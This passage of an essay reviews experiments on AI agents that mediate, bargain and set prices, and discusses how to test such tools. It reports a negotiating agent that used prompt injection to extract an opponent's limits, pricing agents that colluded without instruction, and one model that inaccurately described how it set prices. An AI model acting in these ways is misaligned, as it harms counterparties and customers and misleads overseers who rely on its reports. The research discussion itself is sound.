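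Current systems are better at reading a contract than at judging conflicting evidence about the physical world. The builder could give the auditor false time sheets. Neither side can easily confirm that an arbitrator is neutral or that an auditor has deleted anything. Forethought therefore suggests starting with small disputes, especially ones entirely online.

ARIA is funding work on these problems through *Scaling Trust*, a programme with almost £50 million. It includes an "Arena" in Britain, which ARIA expects to open in early 2027, where agents will run small organisations that trade, make payments and operate machines. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes one of the exploratory projects, in which a team studied whether agents that don't trust each other can design, negotiate and keep to their own contracts.

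### Agents that mediate and bargain for people

*LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) reports the closest test of a confidential mediator. In the experiment, 344 people negotiated the sale of a web address in pairs. In half of the experiment, a language model then interviewed each side privately and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted.

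Of the 75 pairs who had reached a deal and received a proposal, 65 accepted it. The price stayed the same in 73 of the proposals. The model mostly added terms that people had left out, such as when to pay and who would handle the transfer. People with the mediator rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 for those without it.

The timing probably helped. A buyer with an urgent deadline will hide it while they are still negotiating the price, because the seller could hold out for more. Once they have agreed on the price, she can safely reveal the deadline, and the seller can admit that he wants to finish quickly too. In an older computer system that required people to reopen the negotiation themselves, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it.

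But people give up little by agreeing to a sensible extra clause, and the experiment measured how satisfied they felt rather than what the terms were worth to them. The control group also had no interview, and some of the people interviewed may have liked the attention. Since the model joined only after a deal, it couldn't prevent the losses in the Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem, which occur when people fail to reach deals because they hide what they would pay.

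*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared different ways of using AI during bargaining. In the experiment, 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Players valued the chips differently, so trades could benefit both sides. In an earlier experiment, groups without AI had captured about 54% of the possible gains. Groups with access to a delegate that made and answered offers by itself captured about 8 percentage points more, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Access to an adviser, or to a coach that commented on people's own plans, made almost no difference.

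The same model powered all three, so the difference probably came from what people did with its suggestions. They often changed or ignored the adviser's proposals and went back to cautious swaps such as one chip for one chip. They also had only 60 seconds a turn, and the model used about ten of them. Players who made their own offers also did better when others in the group could delegate, perhaps because the delegates' trades left everyone with better opportunities. Even so, 44% of participants preferred the adviser and only 19% preferred the delegate.

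### Warmth, preparation and hidden instructions

For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues at MIT and elsewhere ran a much larger test of agents bargaining with each other. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for a negotiating agent. The agents all ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and held about 120,000 negotiations over the sale of a chair, the terms of a lease and a job offer.

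Agents instructed to be friendly reached deals more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the two sides could trade concessions on different issues, this earned them more points overall, although they got less from each deal. Dominant agents got more from each deal but created less value for the two sides together. The overall winner was instructed to prepare thoroughly by working out its goals, its limits and what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for the value it created, the value it kept and how satisfied its counterparts were.

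The agent that kept the most value for itself in the contest used prompt injection, which wouldn't work on a person. It hid commands in its messages that made the opposing agent reveal its bargaining position, then pressed for terms close to the other side's limit. It ranked poorly overall because the contest also scored how the other side felt, and it was in the bottom 4% on that measure. A company selling to one-time customers has less reason to care how they feel. The overall winner's instructions included protection against such attacks, so anyone sending an agent to bargain needs some defence as well as a good strategy.

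Agents can also fail their owners when nobody is attacking them. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine models haggle over real products, from electronics to houses. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its owner's budget in about 12% of cases. Some buying agents told the seller how much they could spend, although their instructions discouraged it, and then paid more than the list price. Others kept haggling after the seller had named a final price, until time ran out. These models are now old, but a spending limit that the payment system enforces is a sensible precaution with any model.

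### Whether the stronger agent wins

The same experiment suggests that a better model gains partly at the other side's expense. Against a strong model, sellers using a weak model received 7 to 14% less than when both sides used the same strong model, and buyers using a weak model paid about 1 to 2% more.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real belongings. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each got $100 to spend. Their agents then negotiated for a week without consulting them. One agent bought a man a snowboard identical to one he already owned. In the market whose deals counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees brought in the goods they had sold.

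The company also ran three markets whose deals didn't count. In two of them, each person had an equal chance of getting Claude Opus 4.5, then its most powerful model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, roughly 12 or 13% of the average price of about $20. One broken folding bicycle sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

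People with the weaker model, Haiku, didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals almost exactly as fair as people with the stronger model did. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and the stronger model in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants all worked for the company that made both models, and the sums were small. But the goods and preferences were real, so this is still the best evidence so far that a weaker agent can put people at a disadvantage without their knowledge.

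Other results make the size of the advantage uncertain. In simulated supply-chain bargaining, *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that a more capable buying agent reached more balanced deals instead of winning more for its owner. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found no consistent link between a model's size and its bargaining results. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) warns that rankings of AI negotiators are less certain than they look. Someone choosing an agent would therefore learn more from its record in similar deals than from its general reputation, but ordinary users can rarely see that record.

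### Cartels and plotters

The main objection is that conspirators have transaction costs too. Firms that want to fix prices need to find willing partners, agree on a price and catch cheats. People planning a coup have to learn, without exposing themselves, who else would join. A confidential mediator that activates a pledge only when enough people have signed would help both groups as much as it helps neighbours.

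Firms may not even need a mediator to keep prices high. Suppose two shops each earn $100 a week if both charge a high price and $60 if both charge a low one. A shop that undercuts the other earns $150 for a week, but then the other cuts its price too and both earn $60 from then on. Undercutting gains $50 once and loses $40 in every later week. If a shop values a dollar earned next week at 90 cents today, and discounts later weeks at the same rate, the later losses add up to $360. That outweighs the $50 gain, so the shop keeps its price high. Two patient shops can therefore overcharge their customers without communicating.

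*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes work by Fish and colleagues, apparently the first to test whether language models would collude on prices without being told to. In *Faithful yet Collusive*, Lee and Park (2026) tested nine models in simulated markets with two or three firms and found that models could keep prices above the competitive level. *Institutional AI* cites a 2024 experiment in which firms run by language models divided several markets among themselves without communicating directly.

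Reading the models' written reasoning is not enough of a safeguard. In Lee and Park's experiment, the most collusive model openly reported its intention to cooperate but inaccurately described how it set prices. The model that described its pricing most accurately also charged more than the competitive price.

Collusion is easier between identical agents in a simple simulated market than between real competitors. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) finds that differences in patience undermine it. If one of the two shops values each week's profit at half as much as the previous week's, it counts the later losses from cutting its price as $40 in total, less than the $50 it gains immediately, so it cuts its price. This is somewhat reassuring, but if most firms buy their pricing agents from the same few suppliers, the agents may be more alike than the firms are.

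Forethought acknowledges that these tools could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plan coups. It argues that someone will probably build them anyway, that the rest of society can use them to organise against the same threats, and that designers can choose versions that favour defence. For example, a mediator could refuse to help competing sellers agree on prices, or keep sealed records that a court could open. A tool that works only in public would help 10,000 residents facing a polluter more than six people planning a coup, because the residents lose little by being seen.

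This is a reasonable guide to what to build first, but it has two weaknesses. Some of the most valuable negotiations, such as peace talks, need secrecy as much as a cartel does. And no rule for mediators will prevent collusion between pricing agents that never use one, so competition authorities would have to examine the agents' prices, or limit what the agents may see and how quickly they may react.

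Honest agreements can harm outsiders too. The builder and her ten neighbours might agree to move the drilling to mid-morning, when it disturbs a school that nobody invited to negotiate. An agent that searches for everyone affected would help, but only if its owner wants to find them.

### Money, rights and public argument

Even with equally good agents, bargaining favours people who have money. Suppose a builder wants to start work early on one of two streets, and a family on each would lose the same amount of sleep. One family can't pay this month's rent and accepts $50, while the other is comfortably off and wants $1,000. The builder will choose the poorer family's street. This is efficient when measured by willingness to pay, even though the noise is equally loud on both streets.

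Krier recognises this, citing a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs cash. He proposes vouchers that would give everyone a decent agent, much as public defenders give everyone a lawyer. These would reduce the kind of disadvantage Anthropic found, but the family behind on its rent would still accept $50, even with better advice. He also wants some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, to go to a vote in which everyone counts equally, and says that elected governments should decide who starts with which rights. Both are good answers, but they leave the hardest decisions, including which questions the market may settle, to ordinary politics.

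If agents settle most disputes privately, people may lose the benefits of settling them in public. When a town debates building hours in public, the builder hears from the night-shift nurse, people who don't live near a site learn what others put up with, and the town ends up with one rule that anyone can look up and criticise. With ten private contracts, the nurse gets her payment, but nobody else hears her reasons. Forethought worries that automated coordination might make people more selfish if it replaces the social pressures that encourage them to consider others.

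Public meetings also have serious faults. They favour people who have free evenings and speak forcefully, and the nurse may well be asleep or at work. A town could keep some of the benefits of both meetings and negotiated agreements by publishing the agreements' terms and prices without names, and using them when it next debates the general rule. If nearly every street accepts seven o'clock starts for a small payment, the town probably has the wrong rule. If only poor streets accept them, the councillors should find out why.

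## How the claims could be tested

The councillors could learn from published prices where residents accept early starts, but not whether the bargaining agents had left the town better off. To find that out, they would have to define "better off" and compare the town with similar towns without agents, including enough towns to rule out luck.

### What would count against each premise

The five premises of the argument for AI prosthetics are too broad to test directly, but each implies a narrower claim that could turn out to be false.

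| Premise | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People and groups fall short of their own standards, at great cost | After seeing the relevant facts, people would change many decisions and gain a lot by it | They stand by most decisions, or would gain little by changing them |
| The main cause is scarce attention, information, patience, trust or means of commitment | Supplying what is scarce, without any AI, removes much of the shortfall | People with reminders, time and free, enforceable contracts do about as badly |
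| AI agents supply these things cheaply, without the same errors | Agents are right on most questions that people get wrong, at a lower cost even with checking | Agents fail on the same questions, or checking them takes longer than doing the work |
| People adopt the agents, use them well and keep authority | After a year, most people in a random sample still use the aid and reject errors that researchers plant in its advice | Most people drop it, or accept planted errors as readily as good advice |
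| The gains add up and outweigh misuse | Towns where most people have agents do better overall, counting people without agents | Users gain only what others lose |

The second prediction is the easiest to test because the experiment needs no AI. An experimenter could give groups in the public goods game a ready-made pledge form and enforce the pledge free of charge. If they still ended up with about 10 tokens each, the effort and expense of arranging a pledge were not what kept them from cooperating, and agents that reduce them would be of little use.

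Historians could test the same premise on a larger scale by studying wars. Qureshi's *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a guide for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, cites the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon argues that when leaders go to war despite a less damaging alternative, it is often because they can't share information or make reliable commitments. Historians could choose a list of wars in advance and judge whether verified information or a binding promise would have made possible a deal that both sides preferred. Wars that would have happened anyway would count against the premise.

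The fifth premise depends partly on how often people would use the tools to do harm. Qureshi guesses that truly malicious people are fairly rare and that most harmful decisions come from misunderstanding or poor coordination. A test would have to measure how much good or harm each use does, as well as count the good and bad uses. If 99 agreements each save people $1,000 and one price-fixing deal costs customers $200,000, the tool has done more harm than good.

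No trial can establish the strong claim that better tools could get humanity safely through the dangers it creates. Researchers could partly test it by giving teams of experienced officials an invented crisis with no close precedent and letting half of the teams use AI. The claim would be doubtful if the aided teams did no better, but a better performance would support it only weakly, because real leaders might not use the tools or might want different things from them.

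### Choosing what to measure

Overall accuracy can make a useless adviser look good. In the medical test example, only 1% of people have the disease, so a program that told everyone they were healthy would be right 99% of the time and miss everyone who had it. A trial should therefore report missed illnesses and false alarms separately.

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and results. A forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days for which she said 70%. But someone can be perfectly calibrated and know almost nothing. Suppose it rains in a town on 30 days out of 100. A forecaster who says 30% every day is perfectly calibrated. A second forecaster says 60% on 40 of the days, of which 24 are wet, and 10% on the other 60, of which 6 are wet. She is perfectly calibrated too, but only her forecasts help people decide whether to take an umbrella. The Brier score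 reflects this difference. It is 0.21 for the first forecaster and 0.15 for the second, and lower is better.

Many important decisions can't be scored against a correct answer, or not for decades. *Imagining and building wise machines*, by Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, calls the abilities people use on such problems "wisdom". These include recognising the limits of one's own knowledge and balancing conflicting interests. Existing tests of how well AI systems judge their own thinking mostly measure calibration on well-defined tasks, so the paper suggests starting with the tasks psychologists use to measure wise reasoning in people. Participants read about a dilemma, such as a conflict between people they care about, and reflect on what to do next. Raters then score the reasoning against criteria the researchers chose in advance. Testing AI models would require new versions of the dilemmas,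 because the originals may be in their training text.

A fluent model could write what raters like to read without reasoning well, a risk that Johnson and colleagues recognise when they discuss training. A test of a prosthetic would be more useful if it scored the person rather than the model. Raters who didn't know who had used the aid could score what a person wrote with its help, and then what the same person wrote some months later without it. That would help show whether wise AI would act as a cognitive prosthetic or lead to a decline in human wisdom, a question Johnson and colleagues leave open.

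Delegates, and programs that interrupt impulsive actions, can be tested by later endorsement, asking people some weeks later whether they stand by what they did. The results can mislead if some people don't answer. Suppose 100 people try a program that holds back angry emails, and 60 of them answer a survey a month later. If 54 are glad they used it, the developer can advertise 90% approval. But if the other 40 deleted the program in irritation, the true figure is 54%. People may also endorse a result because they can't see what they missed, as in Anthropic's market, where people with the weaker agent rated their deals as fair as people with the stronger agent did. Researchers therefore need an independent measure, such as the price.

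For groups, a natural outcome is how much of the possible gain from cooperation they capture:

share of the gain = (group's total − total without cooperation) / (best possible total − total without cooperation)

In the public goods game, four players have a total of 40 tokens if nobody gives and 80 if everyone gives everything. A group that ends with 70 has gained 30 of the possible 40 extra tokens, or 75%. Dividing 70 by 80 would give 88%, but by that measure a group that never cooperated would score 50%.

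This measure does not reflect how the gain is divided. In the six-player collective-risk dilemma, if three players each give all 40 of their units and the other three give nothing, the group reaches the target and keeps 120 units, the same total as if everyone had given 20. The measure also excludes effects on people outside the group, so a perfectly successful cartel scores 100%.

### Choosing the comparison

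Suppose 100 patients use an AI adviser to interpret a test result, and 78 of them get it right. Whether that is a good result depends on what the researchers compare it with. Some invented figures show how much the choice matters:

| Comparison | Correct out of 100 | Result for patients with the AI adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with no aid | 55 | 23 more correct |
| Patients with a search engine | 70 | 8 more correct |
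| Patients who phone a nurse | 80 | 2 fewer correct |
| The AI alone | 90 | 12 fewer correct |

A search engine is usually a fairer baseline for an AI adviser than unaided thinking, because few people with a worrying letter would think about it without looking anything up. A company selling the adviser would probably still advertise the comparison with unaided thinking. Search engines now often place AI summaries above their results, so researchers have to record whether participants saw them.

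The comparison with the nurse matters to a clinic considering closing its telephone line. It has to include cost and waiting time, since a slightly worse answer at midnight may be more useful than a better one on Monday. In the last row, patients lose 12 correct answers by misunderstanding or overruling the AI. This comparison is the cheapest to add because it needs no extra participants.

A control group should also spend about as much time on the task and get as much attention, as in the conspiracy experiments.

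### Why repeated use needs its own design

A patient may use an adviser once, but a doctor may use it thirty times a day and treat it quite differently after a few months. Wang and Baiocchi therefore define three more effects alongside the skilling effect. Suppose researchers compare four groups of doctors in the same month of a trial:

| When the doctors had the adviser | Correct diagnoses out of 100 |
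|---|---|
| Never | 70 |
| For the first time this month | 80 |
| Every month, including this one | 85 |
| Every month until this one | 62 |

The immediate effect is 80 − 70 = 10 points. The habituation effect, which comes from getting used to the adviser, is 85 − 80 = 5 points. Together they give the global effect of 15 points, which is often the only effect a trial is designed to measure. The skilling effect is 62 − 70 = −8 points, so these doctors have come to depend on the adviser. A trial that never removed the adviser would show the 15-point gain but not this loss.

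The signs of the first two effects also suggest what to fix. If the adviser does harm at first but helps later, doctors should practise with it before they use it on patients. If it helps at first and the benefit then shrinks, they may be trusting it too much or starting to ignore it. These two problems need different remedies, and Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing the doctors to find out which is occurring.

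To measure all four effects, they propose a "stepped double wedge" design, which randomly assigns doctors to one of ten schedules. In a five-month trial, some doctors always have the adviser and some never do. Others start in the second, third, fourth or fifth month, and the rest have it from the beginning and stop in one of those months. Every month from the second onwards therefore includes all four kinds of doctor in the table. They can be compared within the same month, which matters because doctors gain experience and patients change with the seasons. The doctors who stop early could also show whether a lost skill comes back, or whether the drop was mostly the surprise of working alone again.

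Switching the adviser on or off for each patient is a simpler design, but it can give a badly wrong estimate of the effect of regular use. In one of Wang and Baiocchi's models, doctors agree with the adviser more often as they get used to it, whether or not it is right. Suppose there are two possible diagnoses and the adviser is right 80% of the time. Each extra percentage point of agreement then raises accuracy by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 points. If constant use raises agreement by 10 points immediately and by another 20 through habit, accuracy rises by 30 × 0.6 = 18 points. Doctors who see the adviser for only half their patients form only half the habit, so the simpler trial would show a gain of (10 + 10) × 0.6 = 12 points.

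In simulations of this model, the staggered design estimated the average effect more accurately than the simpler design only when the trial included at least about 175 doctors if the habit was strong, or about 3,700 if it was weak. A small clinic can't run such a trial alone, and even a large hospital might have to join with others.

### Why groups have to be the unit

A doctor's diagnoses can show whether an adviser helps her, but testing claims about cooperation requires many separate groups. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 8 of 12 groups without delegates reached the target, compared with 13 of 15 groups that used ready-made delegates. Each group counts as one result because its six members succeeded or failed together.

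Fisher's exact test can estimate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least this large. Six of the 27 groups failed. If delegates made no difference, four or more of those failures would fall among the 12 groups of people about 22% of the time. Results at least as unlikely in the other direction account for another 14%. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore about 0.36, far above the usual threshold of 0.05. Treating the 162 participants as independent successes and failures would wrongly give a *p*-value below 0.01.

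The difference of 20 percentage points may still be real. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from delegates lowering the success rate by 12 points to raising it by 52, so the experiment says little either way. To plan a better one, let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the two true success rates and *m* their average. The number of groups needed in each arm is approximately

*n* = [1.96 × √(2*m*(1 − *m*)) + 0.84 × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

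The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 0.05, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For a rise from 67% to 87%, *n* is about 68 groups in each arm, or some 410 people. Fisher's test is stricter than this formula and would need about 78 groups in each arm. With arms of 12 and 15 groups, the original experiment had less than a one-in-four chance of detecting a true rise of that size.

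Fernández Domingos and colleagues report in the main text of their article that group success increased, but give no significance test for the difference. *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, the earlier version by Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021), does not give one either, and acknowledges a small, narrow sample. The participants were mostly university students, and the pandemic prevented further sessions with customised delegates and mixed groups. The groups in which people played for themselves came from an earlier experiment, so the researchers did not randomly assign participants to play for themselves or delegate.

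Domingos and colleagues suggest that telling players which delegates the others have chosen might help more groups reach the target. This would make a good third arm because it would test whether delegates can influence other people's choices as well as commit their owners to a choice. But improvements get harder to detect as the success rate approaches 100%. Detecting a rise from 87% to 95% would take about 200 groups in each arm. Measuring how much of the possible gain each group captured, instead of only whether it reached the target, would provide more information per group.

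### What happens when everyone has the aid

Most trials give an aid to a few people when hardly anyone else has it. Suppose 1,000 people apply for 100 jobs, and an AI aid makes an applicant one and a half times as likely to get a job as someone without it.

| Applicants with the aid | Chance of a job with it | Chance without it | Average chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 15% | 10% | 10% |
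| Half | 12% | 8% | 10% |
| All | 10% | n/a | 10% |

If researchers gave the aid to a random half of applicants, they would find that it raised an applicant's chance of getting a job by 4 percentage points. If everyone had it, the gain would disappear, because there would still be only 100 jobs. An ordinary trial can also miss benefits. In the chip-trading experiment, delegates seemed to help other players too, so comparing players within a group would have understated the delegates' value.

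One remedy is to vary how many people have the aid. Researchers could offer it to nobody in some towns and to a tenth, half or all of the residents in others, and then measure how everyone does, including people without it. Wang and Baiocchi make a similar point about hospitals, where doctors influence one another's opinion of an adviser and may compete for the same intensive-care beds. Researchers would then have to randomise whole hospitals rather than individual doctors. A trial with 68 towns in each arm would take much more work than one with 68 groups of students.

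A staggered roll-out is easier to arrange because every town eventually gets the aid and only the order is random. It also eases the conflict between testing and speed. Johnson and colleagues want AI systems to be introduced slowly because no benchmark can fully predict how wisely they will act in the real world. Qureshi worries about delay because getting good tools for verifying agreements a few months earlier could help people settle safety commitments before dangerous AI systems arrive. With a staggered roll-out, some places can start at once while the others provide a comparison. But that comparison ends when the last town joins, so the trial can't measure effects after ten years. For effects on a whole country or on relations between great powers, there may be no second case for comparison.

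### Opponents and new models

People who want to exploit an agent will study it and change their methods, but the opponents in most experiments do not. Even if 100 attacks on a negotiating agent all fail, attacks of that kind could still succeed 3% of the time, because at that rate there is about a 5% chance that all 100 would fail (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A new kind of attack may succeed far more often.

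ARIA's planned Arena will pay red teams to demonstrate weaknesses in the organisations that other teams' agents run. The prize pool is several million pounds. This should find many faults that a fixed test would miss, although a criminal who discovers a valuable weakness may earn more by keeping quiet.

Researchers should also test delegates in mixed groups, since a single Qwen player made most groups of Gemini players fail in the collective-risk dilemma. The tests should combine models from different companies with simple programs, selfish agents and agents that malfunction, in varying proportions. The mixtures tested may still not resemble the ones people eventually use.

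Results about AI also go out of date quickly. If a trial takes a year to plan, run and publish, the model it tested may be obsolete before anyone reads the results. Researchers can prepare for this by keeping their materials and analysis ready to rerun whenever an important new model is released. They should also test the old model again each time, because otherwise a change in the results might come from different participants rather than the new model. This is easier with models that researchers can download and keep than with models that a company can withdraw. The conspiracy dialogues, which were repeated with a newer model, set a good precedent.

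Long trials are also harder because the model may change partway through. Wang and Baiocchi assume a fixed algorithm that gives everyone the same kind of recommendation, and they acknowledge that language models don't fit this assumption. Their design can still work if the model is updated for everyone, because new and experienced users have the same version in any given month. It works less well if the assistant remembers its users. An experienced doctor might then do better because she understands the assistant or because it has learned about her. Researchers could separate these effects by giving some experienced doctors a copy with its memory erased.

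### Who is doing this work

Qureshi counts only a handful of projects building such tools and guesses that "something like a few hundred" thoughtful and entrepreneurial people could usefully work on them at this stage. Forethought's researchers think the number is higher. Besides building tools, Qureshi recommends work that would help with testing, such as designing benchmarks and collecting data on past mistakes in forecasting and negotiation.

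Qureshi argues against relying on companies to develop these tools, because there is money in forecasting for financial traders but much less in tools for thinking about ethics, and even profitable tools may arrive too late. The case for outside funding seems even stronger for tests, because a company has little commercial reason to find out whether its customers can manage without its product.

The Future of Life Foundation's *Fellowship on AI for Human Reasoning* offered fellows stipends of $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks, from July to October 2025, on pilot projects for reasoning and coordination. That is long enough to build a prototype and try it with some users, but too short to find out whether those users lose skills over a year. Money is less of an obstacle for some of the laboratory tests, since two arms of 410 people would cost about $25,000 at $30 per participant, the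 same as the smallest stipend.

The British agency's programme is much larger. ARIA's *Scaling Trust call for proposals* (2026) offered grants of £100,000 to £3 million for projects lasting 3 to 18 months. ARIA planned to fund four to six teams to build tools, three research centres, and another four to twelve research teams. It now accepts proposals at any time and reviews them quarterly, but expects to fund only a few this way. Most of the money is for making agents secure and able to prove what they have done, which would help with the third premise but wouldn't show whether people's lives go better. The Arena, which ARIA originally planned to launch in the third quarter of 2026, is also behind schedule.

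Researchers in the neighbouring field of cooperative AI study how AI systems can work together and with people. One of the fellows named in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* plans to build the kind of test needed for the fifth premise, an environment with decoy agents that try to draw other agents into collusion.
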